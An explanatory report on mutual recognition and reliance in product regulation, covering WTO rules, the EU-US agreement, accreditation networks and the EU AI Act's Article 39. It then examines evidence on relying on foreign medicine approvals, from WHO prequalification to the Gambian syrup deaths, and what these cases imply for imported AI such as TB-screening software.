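Governments have accepted each other's product checks for decades, but what they accept varies widely. Most mutual recognition agreements cover only the competence of foreign assessors, and neither country has to adopt the other's rules. A similar agreement on AI would be useful to an importing country only if that country had its own AI rules for foreign assessors to apply.

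### Four kinds of recognition

Suppose a regulator in Mozambique has to decide whether hospitals may use TB software from South Korea. It could accept foreign work in four ways:

- **Test results.** The regulator accepts a Korean laboratory's report on how many TB cases the software found, and uses it in its own decision. Tractor test codes work roughly like this.
- **Assessors.** The regulator accepts that a particular Korean laboratory is competent to assess software against Mozambique's rules. If the laboratory certifies the software, Mozambique doesn't test it again.
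- **Rules.** The regulator treats Korea's rules as equivalent to its own, so software that meets them can go on sale in Mozambique.
- **Approvals.** The regulator accepts Korea's approval of the product. It can do this unilaterally, without a treaty and without Korea accepting anything in return. Many countries use WHO prequalification of medicines in a similar way.

*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) explains that mutual recognition agreements normally cover assessors, and it counts more than 130 such agreements. Recognition of rules is much rarer. The paper found only two full examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both depend on unusually close economic and political ties.

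If an importer such as Mozambique recognises Korean assessors, it can require a Korean laboratory to run a test on people with HIV. If it accepts Korea's rules or approvals instead, it gets whatever evidence the Korean regulator asked for.

An importing country can also recognise foreign assessors without a treaty. Japan considered treaties too expensive to negotiate and maintain, so it chose seven foreign assessors itself for a few kinds of goods. Hong Kong accepts every telecoms assessor accredited under an Asia-Pacific arrangement. Correia de Brito and colleagues say this approach is cheap once there is trust.

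### What WTO rules require

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* limits how far governments can insist on their own checks. Three of its articles deal with recognition:

- Under **Article 2.7**, members must give "positive consideration" to treating other members' technical regulations as equivalent, if these adequately fulfil the aims of their own.
- **Article 6** is stronger. Members must accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that it gives the same assurance as their own procedures. They can first ask for talks about the assessors' competence. The article encourages mutual recognition agreements but does not require them.
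- Under **Article 9**, members must set up and join international systems for conformity assessment wherever practicable.

All three leave the importing government a lot of discretion. Article 6 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to take accreditation into account as a sign of competence, but they can still decide that it isn't enough. Accreditation bodies sometimes suggest otherwise. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), for example, has a page headed "The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade recognises the ILAC MRA", although Article 6 doesn't mention ILAC.

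The agreement also makes standards from committees such as SC 42 matter to countries that had no part in writing them, because members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. But developing countries aren't expected to use standards that don't suit their development, financial or trade needs.

Under these rules, a check can't be stricter than the importer needs for adequate confidence, given the risks, and it must treat foreign and domestic products alike. The evidence from Uganda and Ho Chi Minh City would help to justify a compulsory local test of TB software, because it shows that accuracy depends on the patients. After an update, the assessor may check only what is needed to show that the product still conforms. Retesting the software on the same set of X-rays would be easy to defend, but repeating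 a trial with 13,900 people for every new version would not.

The agreement has two limits that matter for AI. First, it excludes services, and a subscription to a cloud model may count as one, even though a program on a laptop looks like a product. Second, it doesn't cover the specifications that public bodies write for their own purchases, which fall under a separate agreement that many countries haven't joined. A public hospital can therefore often set stricter requirements for what it buys than its government can impose through regulation.

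Richer members must also advise poorer ones on request and help them set up regulators and assessment bodies, with priority for the least developed countries. However, this help is given on "mutually agreed terms", so the donor largely decides how much to give.

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the US

The EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 after four years of negotiations. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* left each side's standards and regulations in place and had a separate annex for each of six sectors. Correia de Brito and colleagues traced what happened to them:

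| Sector | Preparation period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other) | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years | Never in operation |
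| Inspections of drug factories | 3 years | In operation only from 2017, under a new annex |

By 2016 only two annexes were working, and they covered about a fifth of the trade that the agreement was meant to help.

Telecoms was the easiest sector because manufacturers increasingly followed the same international standards. Even there, the annex soon became less important, because the EU started letting manufacturers declare their own equipment compliant. The annex on boats dealt with safety, and it failed when the EU added requirements on noise and emissions. AI rules are also changing quickly, so an AI agreement would need a way to handle new requirements.

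The annex on electrical safety failed because the authorities didn't trust each other. European assessors needed approval from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, before they could certify goods for the US. OSHA received applications from 15 member states, mostly in languages other than English, and rejected several because of the language or missing information. It also insisted on visiting the assessors, although under the annex it was supposed to rely on European authorities for that, and began to charge for the work. The EU considered this unfair because American manufacturers could sell in Europe by declaring their own products compliant.

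A similar agreement that the US signed with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in 2005 included only the three annexes then in operation, according to the American standards agency NIST.

### How drug-factory inspections succeeded

The annex on drug factories covers inspections of good manufacturing practice, meaning whether a factory has the controls to make a medicine consistently and safely. In the first attempt, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to examine each member state's laws and practices, and the two sides never finished the planned preparation. The second attempt took these steps:

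1. From about 2010, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) carried out joint inspections and shared inspection plans and results. FDA staff also watched audits of national agencies in Europe, as PharmTech reported.
2. In 2012, a US law revived the idea by giving the FDA new authority to make such agreements, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*.
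3. In June 2017, the European Commission confirmed that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to the EU's.
4. On 1 November 2017, the FDA recognised the first eight European authorities, the minimum for the annex to take effect. EMA called this unprecedented for the FDA.
5. On 11 July 2019, the FDA recognised the last of the 28, Slovakia's, four days before the deadline.

The EU had to assess one agency, while the FDA had to assess 28, which took it five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. By the time the FDA finished, 21 years had passed since the original agreement. The two sides have since extended the arrangement. GMP Compliance's *EMA Questions & Answers on Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA) with US updated* explains that the EU has also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries since October 2025.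 The FDA finished assessing Europe's inspectors of veterinary medicines in May 2026, according to GMP Publishing.

All this effort led the two sides to recognize each other's inspections, but each still decides for itself which drugs to approve. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists other agreements of this kind only with Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a factory inspection is an audit of how a company develops, tests and updates its software. Mozambique can't easily send auditors to Seoul, but it could accept the findings of a Korean audit and still test the software on its own patients. Each country would then do the work it is better placed to do. But drug inspectors had decades of experience with detailed rules before the FDA trusted them, whereas Europe's first harmonised AI standard, on quality management, dates from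 October 2026.

### Networks of accreditation bodies and laboratories

If ten countries made agreements in pairs and each assessed the other nine, they would need 90 assessments. They would need only ten if a joint team assessed each country once on behalf of the whole group.

Accreditation bodies review each other's work, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable. Until 2025 they did this through two networks, ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. On 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over from both with its own recognition arrangement (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and creates no duties for governments, but a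 regulator can choose to accept the assessors it covers.

A laboratory in Nairobi could therefore get an AI-testing accreditation that counts in Berlin. But an accreditation covers particular kinds of tests, and AI has few that everyone accepts so far. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, argues that the general procedures for certifying AI already exist. Kuch and Kirmes work for Germany's accreditation body, so they have some interest in the existing system. But they acknowledge that nobody has agreed how to measure bias in a dataset, how much bias is acceptable, or when a model counts as robust. So two accredited laboratories could test the same model competently and reach opposite conclusions.

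Electrical goods have long had such agreed tests. *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes a scheme for sharing test reports run by the IECEE, the IEC's system for assessing electrical equipment. A manufacturer has its product tested once against an IEC standard. A national certification body then issues a certificate with the test report, and the manufacturer can use both to get certified in other member countries. According to the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, the scheme has 52 member bodies and about 276 laboratories, and experts from other members audit each applicant on site.

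Countries in the scheme can have different rules, but a country that departs from the IEC standard has to declare the difference, and the IECEE publishes it. The laboratory can then test for the national differences of every country where the manufacturer wants to sell and include the results in the same report.

This would suit AI well. Countries could agree on a common test for TB software, and Mozambique could declare an additional requirement for people with HIV. But testing for that requirement would be harder than testing for a different voltage or plug, which a laboratory can usually do with equipment it already has. The laboratory would need several hundred X-rays from people with HIV, with confirmed TB results, and someone would have to collect them and keep them secret from the software companies.

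### What Article 39 of the EU AI Act does

Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies, if they meet the Act's requirements for those bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The article has applied since August 2025.

The European Commission's *Recital 127* page gives the reasoning behind it. The recital refers to the EU's duties under the WTO agreement and states that the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. An earlier draft would have favoured rich countries by directing the Commission towards those at a comparable level of technical development. The final text mentions only "third countries", so poorer countries are eligible, although their assessors must meet the same requirements.

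No agreement under Article 39 seems to cover AI yet. There is little urgency, since the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

An agreement would mainly help a country that wants to export AI to Europe. Suppose a company in Nairobi develops a face recognition system and needs a notified body's certificate to sell it in the EU. With an agreement, a Kenyan assessor could examine the system in Nairobi against the EU's rules. This would save the company money and give the assessor experience. The agreement would not require anyone to check a French system that a Kenyan ministry is buying, because the Act covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose output people use there.

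Even the benefit to exporters would be limited, because only the biometric uses in Annex III can involve a notified body. Most of the other assessments by notified bodies would be of AI in medical devices, machinery and other regulated products.

Kenya could ask for an agreement that works in both directions, with European assessors certifying AI against Kenyan requirements before it leaves Europe. That would check imports, but Kenya would first have to write the requirements, and it would also need a right to see the provider's documents. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a provider can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to its European customers, because keeping two sets of documents costs little. A Kenyan buyer could therefore receive the same system that a European assessor examined, without the evidence to show that it is the same.

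### National AI laws and American trade deals

A foreign assessment can replace a national one only if the law requires an assessment. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are binding. Under South Korea's AI law, companies should try to get high-impact AI certified in advance but don't have to, so a foreign certificate may reassure a customer without replacing any compulsory check.

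Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires some high-risk systems to be certified by an outside assessor that Vietnam has registered or recognised. A certificate from a European notified body would therefore count only if Vietnam recognised that body. The law's wording lets Vietnam either negotiate a treaty or pick foreign assessors itself, as Japan did.

Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had not finished their AI laws as of August 2026, so they could still settle this question in the text. If the Kenyan and Nigerian bills let only local firms qualify as accredited AI auditors, the few that exist may have more work than they can handle. If foreign firms can qualify without any knowledge of local conditions, their audits may miss problems that matter most there.

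In recent trade deals with the US, some countries have agreed to accept American approvals unilaterally. In a joint statement with the US in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to accept FDA certificates and earlier FDA marketing authorisations for medical devices and medicines. Argentina made a similar commitment in November 2025. These commitments cover some AI, such as software that reads X-rays, because the FDA regulates it as a medical device. They don't cover chatbots or welfare scores, which the FDA doesn't approve.

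These commitments are not mutual, since the US didn't promise to accept Indonesian or Argentine device approvals. They also make it harder for a regulator to demand local evidence before a product goes on sale. But a hospital in Jakarta can still test the software on its own X-rays before deciding whether to buy it.

### Who gains from recognition

Correia de Brito and colleagues reviewed the economic studies and found that mutual recognition agreements generally increase trade, though the evidence is not very strong. Governments rarely report how often companies use the agreements, and hardly anyone has measured what repeated tests cost.

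The gains from mutual recognition are probably modest, because most of the cost of non-tariff barriers comes from differences in the rules. One estimate put that cost at 21.5% for American goods exported to the EU and 25.4% for European goods exported to the US. Correia de Brito and colleagues think repeated testing and certification account for only a few percentage points of this. In telecoms, which had a working mutual recognition agreement, the cost was still 19% to 23%.

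Countries outside an agreement can lose trade. Chen and Mattoo found in 2008 that agreements increased trade between members, but that exports from excluded countries, mostly developing ones, fell if the agreement applied only to goods made in member countries. Few agreements have this restriction, according to the OECD review. Reyes studied how the EU adopted international standards for electronics and suggested another explanation in 2012, which was that more firms started to export to the EU and exporters from developing countries found it harder to compete.

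Adopting a rich partner's rules can also reduce trade with developing countries. Disdier, Fontagné and Cadot studied Mediterranean countries that had aligned their rules with the EU's. They estimated that adopting the EU's assessment procedures reduced these countries' trade with other developing countries as much as a 38% tariff would have. A country that copied the EU's AI procedures might make it harder to buy a cheap Kiswahili model from a developer in a neighbouring country who can't afford the paperwork.

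All these studies concern physical goods, and they measure trade rather than safety. They help predict which AI companies would benefit from an agreement, but not whether the software would work better for patients in Maputo. The companies that gain most would probably be established exporters in countries with many accredited assessors. A country that imports AI but exports none would gain mainly from faster and cheaper access to products, and from the foreign assessors' work if their tests covered the right things.

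### What an AI agreement would need

The agreements that worked had several things in common, and AI has only some of them:

| Condition | Situation for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Both countries have requirements for the product | Few importing countries have binding ones |
| Agreed test methods and pass marks | Mostly missing |
| Competent assessors | Few, and mostly in rich countries |
| A way to confirm the assessors' competence | In place, through accreditation |
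| Regulators with experience of each other's work | At an early stage, through joint testing exercises |
| Prompt notice of updates, incidents and withdrawn certificates | Not available to most importers |
| A reason for the exporting country to take part | Weak if the importer's market is small |

Test methods and pass marks seem the most urgent of the missing conditions. Without them, an importing country that recognises a foreign assessor can't know what the assessor's approval means. Notice of updates matters more for AI than for most other products. A new version of TB software can immediately make the existing threshold unsuitable, whereas a telecoms agreement can work for years with occasional meetings.

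Correia de Brito and colleagues expect mutual recognition agreements to be easier for new technologies, because regulators have not yet become attached to their own methods. They also find that agreements rarely work in heavily regulated sectors where countries' rules differ a lot. Medical AI belongs to both groups, because it is a new technology in a sector with established regulators.

Software that detects tuberculosis (TB) would be a better starting point for mutual recognition than AI in general, because a sputum test shows whether the software was right and WHO has already specified what evidence it wants. Several countries could adopt that specification, publish where their own requirements differ, and accept reports from the same few laboratories. They wouldn't need a treaty with the countries where the software is made. Ten countries asking for the same additional test would also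 have a better chance of persuading a company to pay for it than one small country would.

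## Has relying on foreign approval made imported medicines safer?

Relying on foreign approval has sped up the registration of some medicines in poorer countries, but there is much less evidence that it has made medicines safer. When imported medicines have been unsafe, often they had bypassed the importing country's regulator, or the regulator couldn't tell whether they were the products the foreign authority had approved.

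### How a small regulator admits a foreign drug

Burundi's medicines regulator has 33 staff, two of whom inspect factories, according to Mashingia, Aineplan and colleagues (2025) in *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)*. In 2023 it received 342 applications to register generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines*, describe three ways to handle such applications:

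- In a **full review**, the regulator assesses all the scientific data itself.
- In an **abridged review**, it accepts the data that another authority has assessed and considers only local conditions, such as the climate and how doctors will use the drug.
- In a **verification review**, it checks only that a recognised authority has registered the drug and that the drug on offer is "exactly the same product".

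The second and third are forms of reliance, because the regulator still makes the decision. It can draw on several kinds of outside work.

The best-known scheme is WHO prequalification, which began in 1987 with vaccines that UNICEF bought, and it has covered medicines since 2001. When a manufacturer applies, WHO reviews its data, inspects its factories and, for some products, runs its own tests. WHO puts products that pass on a public list that UN agencies and donors buy from, and it keeps inspecting the factories. The list had more than 1,700 products at the end of 2025, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). WHO isn't a regulator, so each country still has to register the product.

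WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* sets out a faster way to do that:

1. The company gives the national regulator the same dossier that WHO approved and declares any differences.
2. The company lets WHO share its assessment, inspection and test reports, which named staff at the regulator can read on a secure platform.
3. The regulator decides within 90 days of getting access and informs WHO and the company within another 30.

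A regulator can also rely on another country's regulator. For years, a "stringent regulatory authority" mostly meant a member of an international group that harmonises drug requirements, and nobody had systematically checked how well each member performed. WHO now evaluates regulators and publishes a list of "WHO-listed authorities" that meet its requirements for particular products and tasks. The list included 39 agencies in August 2025 (WHO, 2025).

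For medical devices, WHO (2026) has so far published only a transitional list of 12 regulators, based on earlier recognition and membership of an international forum. It includes South Korea and the European network but not India, where the TB software maker Qure.ai is based. The list doesn't mention software separately, and WHO leaves responsibility for using the list with the regulator or buyer.

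Importing countries can also get information from certificates issued by the exporting country's regulator. All six East African authorities that supplied data to Ngum and colleagues require a Certificate of a Pharmaceutical Product, in which the regulator states whether the drug is licensed for sale in its own country and whether the regulator inspects the factory. A drug made only for export can also have a certificate, so the importer has to read what the certificate covers.

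Neighbouring countries can also share the work. In the East African Community, assessors from several countries review an application together and make one recommendation. Joint teams also inspect factories, with two inspectors from experienced authorities and one from an authority with less capacity, who learns on the job. Of the 37 factories in Mashingia and colleagues' study, 24 got a certificate and three failed. Another five never sent a plan to correct the problems inspectors found. Most of these factories presumably had a licence from their home regulator, which suggests that a home licence alone is not enough.

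The African Medicines Agency is meant to extend this sharing to the whole continent, though national regulators keep the final decision. In October 2026 it set up seven expert committees, including one for medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation*, 2026). By then 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the agency's treaty (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026), most recently Nigeria (Obinna, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*, 2026).

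### WHO's maturity levels

WHO also grades national regulators on a scale of four maturity levels, which Vandy, Samai and colleagues (2026), in *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*, summarise like this:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | No formal approach |
| 2 | Some elements in place, but the regulator mostly reacts to problems |
| 3 | A stable, formal system that performs most core tasks well |
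| 4 | Continuous improvement in line with the best international practice |

By August 2026, ten African authorities had reached level 3: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe (WHO, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, 2026). Vandy and colleagues found no African authority at level 4 and most of the others at levels 1 or 2.

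A regulator's level applies only to certain products. South Africa's level covers vaccines, as its regulator, SAHPRA (2026), confirmed in August. Mozambique's level covers medicines and imported vaccines, so it does not show that the country's regulator can assess software that reads X-rays.

A level 3 rating also doesn't mean that other countries should rely on a regulator's decisions. *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (Khadem Broojerdi, Salvati and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by WHO staff, quotes a colleague at headquarters who insisted that the grading tool was meant for building capacity, not for choosing which regulators to rely on. WHO created the list of authorities to guide that choice. In practice, regulators also rely on neighbours they know. Burundi accepts an abridged review for products registered in Kenya, Uganda or Tanzania, though only Tanzania is at level 3.

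### How much time reliance saves

From 2020 to 2023, Uganda took an average of 54 to 65 days to approve prequalified medicines by verification and 237 to 284 days to approve generics by full review. Some of that difference is probably due to the applicants, because a company that has passed WHO's assessment already has a complete dossier. The faster route also handled very few products, as Uganda received 35 applications for prequalified medicines in those four years and 3,066 for generics.

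Tanzania got similar speeds without verification. Its full reviews of generics took an average of 61 to 93 days between 2021 and 2023, while Rwanda took 484 days over prequalified medicines in 2022. The authorities supplied these figures themselves in a questionnaire, and some look odd. For example, Tanzania reported longer times for abridged reviews than for full ones.

Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* gives a median of 90 days for collaborative registration, compared with about two years for the ordinary route. The saving is smaller in Uganda, where the ordinary route takes eight or nine months. In an earlier case, an expedited procedure was slower. When the Serum Institute of India applied to register a new meningitis vaccine across Africa from 2010, four countries followed an expedited procedure that WHO recommended and took 15 to 25 months, according to *Regulatory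 Pathways That Facilitated Timely Registration*, compared with three months in Burkina Faso, which followed its own procedure with WHO's support.

The median time for East Africa's joint reviews fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. But after a joint recommendation, a drug still needs national registration before it can be sold. Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 documents in *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, and 8 of them reported delays at that stage.

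Delay also harms patients. New medicines have taken an average of four to seven years to reach sub-Saharan Africa after approval in a rich country, according to *Capacity building in medicines development and regulation in Africa*. But a shorter wait helps patients only if the medicine works, and registration times don't measure whether it does.

### Do medicines with foreign approval pass more tests?

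In 2008, WHO coordinated a survey of malaria medicines in Cameroon, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* reported that 76 of 267 samples (28.5%) did not meet WHO's specifications. According to WHO's *One-third of antimalarial medicines tested in six African countries fail* (2011), 11.6% were so far off that they would probably harm patients directly. Some had too little active ingredient and others dissolved poorly. All six countries had received WHO support to strengthen their controls, so medicines may have been worse in countries without that support.

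That overall rate is a baseline and can't show whether prequalified medicines were better. *Low Prevalence of Substandard and Falsified Antimalarial and Antibiotic Medicines* gives more direct evidence from a survey of health facilities in southern Malawi, where none of the 28 samples of prequalified medicines failed. This is encouraging, but with so few samples the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%. The samples also came from just four manufacturers, and the survey found few bad medicines of any kind.

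Prequalification also can't help patients who never get prequalified products. *Substandard and Falsified Antibiotics and Medicines against Noncommunicable Diseases* reports only one prequalified product among 506 samples of antibiotics and other common medicines collected in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). Only three of the 13 types of medicine in the study were eligible for prequalification. Buying only from Europe would have been expensive, since European medicines cost patients nearly three times as much as Asian and African ones in Cameroon and nearly seven times as much in the DRC.

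Registration by the importing country doesn't guarantee quality either. In Ghana and Togo, 70.8% of registered malaria medicines failed, compared with 84.7% of unregistered ones (*Evaluation of the Quality of Artemisinin-Based Antimalarial Medicines*). In Ghana alone, registered medicines did slightly worse than unregistered ones. *Post-marketing surveillance of anti-malarial medicines used in Malawi* found that 15 of 97 registered samples met the standard, as did 1 of 15 unregistered samples. These failure rates are so far above WHO's that the methods or the places sampled must have differed, but buyers in either study could not have relied on registration to find a good medicine.

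Surveys like these compare prequalified medicines with whatever else is on sale, which is the right comparison for countries that would have no review at all without reliance. A 2020 World Bank report cited by Vandy and colleagues found that Angola had not yet registered any medicines and that Lesotho had no law requiring registration. Such countries would probably gain even from crude reliance. Tanzania, which can fully review a generic in about three months, would gain less from reliance and lose more if the foreign assessment were wrong.

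### Indian-made drugs in Africa

In *Poor Quality Drugs and Global Trade*, Bate, Jin and colleagues (2014) tested 1,470 samples of antibiotics and tuberculosis drugs labelled as made in India, which they had bought in Africa, India and five middle-income countries elsewhere. A sample failed if it had less than 80% of the right amount of active ingredient, and 10.9% failed. Most of these were substandard, meaning that they contained some of the drug but not enough, and the rest contained none.

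Bate and colleagues found that substandard drugs were more common among unregistered products in Africa than among drugs sold in India or the other countries. The difference remained when they compared only samples of the same drug with the same manufacturer's name on the package, so it can't be due only to Africa buying from worse companies. They concluded that Indian manufacturers, export traders or both probably vary quality by destination.

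The Indian government and drug industry objected. Officials called the work a "smear campaign" and said they planned to sue for defamation. Critics argued that the drugs might have degraded in the heat, that the researchers should have contacted manufacturers first, and that the timing was suspicious because the paper came out close to the Indian prime minister's visit to the United States. The researchers answered in *India's misguided response to our findings on the quality of drug exports* (2014). They wrote that the Indian cities in their sample had more hot months than the African ones, and that brand-name ciprofloxacin (an antibiotic) from the United States and Western Europe never tested substandard, even in Africa. In earlier years they had contacted companies about bad samples, but most of the Indian companies never replied.

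This only partly answers the objection about heat, because unregistered drugs may spend longer in hot warehouses and shops than registered ones in the same city. Labels are a bigger problem. A counterfeiter can print a real company's name on a weak tablet, and in these data that company would appear to have cut corners. One Indian company did confirm that a sample bought in Nigeria under its name was a fake. Ciprofloxacin was also the only drug available from all three groups of countries, so the comparison for the other drugs covers only Africa and India.

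The difference between registered and unregistered drugs matters most for reliance. On average, more than 90% of the registered drugs passed, with similar rates in Africa, India and the other countries. Among unregistered drugs, 49.4% passed in Africa and 67.8% in India. The worst products had therefore reached patients without any decision by the local regulator, through reliance or otherwise. This looks more favourable to registration than the results from Ghana, Togo and Malawi, but Bate and colleagues used a basic test. A tablet with 85% of the right dose would pass it but fail many stricter ones.

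### Different versions for different markets

A country that relies on a foreign approval needs to receive the same product that the foreign authority approved. In *Tiered manufacturing of pharmaceuticals as a commercial determinant of health*, Rusatira, Pal and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies make a different version for countries with weak regulators, a practice they call tiered manufacturing. They invited 203 people who work in drug development, manufacturing, purchasing or regulation, and interviewed 31 between May and July 2025. Of those interviewed, 26 were in India and 19 worked in regulatory affairs. Three researchers coded the transcripts by theme.

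The interviewees described tiered manufacturing as common. One said that their company had separate plants, one of which worked to lower standards. Another had seen the same product sent to Europe and to African countries with different grades of excipients (inactive ingredients). Several described shorter stability tests, weaker record-keeping and equipment that made it easier to falsify data. They thought large companies with a reputation to protect were less likely to do this than small ones. They most often gave price as the reason, since governments with little money tend to choose the cheapest bid.

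The study can't show how common the practice is. Rusatira and colleagues didn't test any medicines or inspect any factories, and only about one in six of the people they invited agreed to take part. They found participants through LinkedIn, a government list of certified companies and personal contacts, and asked about tiered manufacturing from the start. People with something to report may have been more willing to talk, although others may have kept quiet to protect their employers. Rusatira and colleagues call the practice "systemic", which is a stronger claim than 31 interviews can support. But they describe several ways in which the version of a medicine made for Africa could be worse than the one made for Europe, and regulators can check for those.

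Suppose Uganda's regulator verifies that a European authority has approved a tablet, and the company then ships tablets from another plant with cheaper ingredients. The regulator would be right about the approval but would have learned nothing about the tablets in the shipment. One interviewee said there was no simple way to tell which companies supply strictly regulated markets, though public lists of American approvals and European ingredient certificates help. Collaborative registration reduces the risk by requiring the company to submit the same dossier it gave WHO and by giving the regulator WHO's reports, which allow a much fuller comparison than an exporter's certificate does.

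### Ecuador's automatic registration

Reliance can also go wrong when the product is identical. Ecuador automatically registers drugs that a leading foreign authority has approved, according to Mena Ayala and Maldonado (2025) in *The therapeutic futility paradox*. The rule does not distinguish ordinary approvals from accelerated ones, which are provisional. The American regulator, for example, may approve a cancer drug on evidence that it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer, on condition that the company runs further trials.

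Mena Ayala and Maldonado studied 25 court cases from 2012 to 2018 in which 36 patients demanded cancer drugs from Ecuador's health ministry. (The paper's abstract gives the number of rulings as five.) All 16 drugs involved had received accelerated approval abroad, and 15 were registered in Ecuador. The European authority had put six of them under additional monitoring. Only three of the 16 had improved survival or quality of life in the main trials for the use in question, but 97% of the rulings cited such benefits.

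These drugs aren't typical of what Ecuador registers, because they are the ones patients sued over. The judges also relied heavily on the patients' own doctors, so the registration rule wasn't the only cause of the rulings. But the paper does identify a gap in the rule, which is that Ecuador copied the foreign authority's approval without the monitoring that went with it. The foreign authority had accepted weak evidence because it could demand more trials and withdraw the drug if they failed. A better rule would have given such drugs a provisional registration that lapsed if the foreign authority withdrew its approval.

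### Contaminated syrup in The Gambia

About 70 children in The Gambia, most of them under five, died of acute kidney injury in an outbreak that began in the summer of 2022. On 5 October, WHO issued an alert about four cough and cold syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana, after laboratory tests found diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol in them. These industrial chemicals damage the kidneys and can get into syrup through contaminated or mislabelled solvents.

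The official statements show how little anyone had checked the syrups. Haryana's drug regulator had licensed Maiden to make them for export. India's health ministry said that the company had sold them only to The Gambia, so no Indian hospital or pharmacist could have noticed a problem first. WHO had not prequalified the syrups. The ministry added that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them. But The Gambia had no laboratory that could test them, and a Gambian government investigation later found that the syrups were not even registered with the country's Medicines Control Agency, as the law required. The government dismissed the agency's two most senior officials.

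At least four checks could have prevented or reduced the deaths:

- **At the factory**, a test of the solvent would have found the chemicals before anyone made the syrup. Inspectors from Haryana listed 12 violations at the plant after the deaths, including missing tests of ingredients, and stopped production.
- **At the border**, customs officers with a list of registered medicines could have stopped the shipment without testing anything.
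- **After import**, a laboratory abroad could have tested a few bottles from each batch.
- **In hospitals**, faster reporting would have helped. A kidney specialist raised the alarm in late July, more than two months before WHO's alert.

Registration alone might not have been enough, because a factory can buy a bad drum of solvent after the regulator has approved a good formula, and only a test of the batch would catch that.

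India's drug regulator disputed the findings in December 2022, telling WHO that samples the company had kept from the same products had passed tests in a government laboratory. Gambian and American investigators nevertheless concluded that the syrups had very probably caused the outbreak. India has required laboratory tests of cough syrup before export since June 2023, and The Gambia started requiring tests of Indian medicines before shipment a month later.

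Besides the Gambian case, Rusatira and colleagues mention recent diethylene glycol poisonings in Uzbekistan and Indonesia. Indonesian companies made the syrups that killed children in Indonesia, so a country can miss this contamination even when it licenses and inspects the manufacturers itself.

### What makes reliance safe

The record suggests four conditions for relying safely on foreign approval, but nobody seems to have tested whether countries that meet all four have better medicines than those that don't.

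The importing country's regulator should check that an imported medicine is the same version the foreign authority approved. The application should name the factory, the ingredients and their grades, and the regulator should compare these with the foreign authority's report. Without that report, the regulator knows only that some version of the product passed. The EU and the US took about two decades to trust each other's drug-factory inspections, so a small regulator shouldn't assume that an exporting country's certificate involves the same care.

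Registering a product gives the regulator a company to hold responsible and a list of what may be on sale. The list is useful only if customs and pharmacies enforce it. In Bate and colleagues' data, unregistered drugs were on sale in both India and Africa.

**Somebody tests samples after import.** A foreign approval covers a formula and a factory, but individual batches can still be defective. A country without its own laboratory can pay one abroad to run the tests, and WHO publishes a list of laboratories it has prequalified. If money is short, it is sensible to test children's syrups and unusually cheap products first.

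**The regulator can recall the product.** This requires legal power, records of where each batch went, and a way to learn of harm reported by domestic hospitals and of withdrawals abroad. The ability to recall matters most for drugs with provisional approval, because evidence against them may emerge years after registration.

The same conditions apply to imported AI, but some are easier to meet for software and others harder. All copies of a software version are identical, so there is no equivalent of a bad batch, and a buyer who has the file can check whether it is the one an assessor tested. But a provider can change software after delivery, which a drug company can't do with a pill. A provider could also sell a smaller or older model to poorer customers under the same brand name, much as some drug companies reportedly sell them medicines made with cheaper ingredients.

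Testing after import also differs between medicines and AI. A laboratory in Switzerland can measure the active ingredient in a tablet from Maputo as well as one in Maputo could, but TB software needs to be tested on X-rays from the people it will screen.

Recalls should be faster for software than for medicines. If the software runs in the cloud, the provider can switch off a faulty version within minutes, while health workers have to collect syrup from pharmacies and homes. But the hospital also has to find the patients whom the faulty version wrongly cleared, so it needs a record of which version read each X-ray.

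## What do machinery, aircraft and other certified equipment show?

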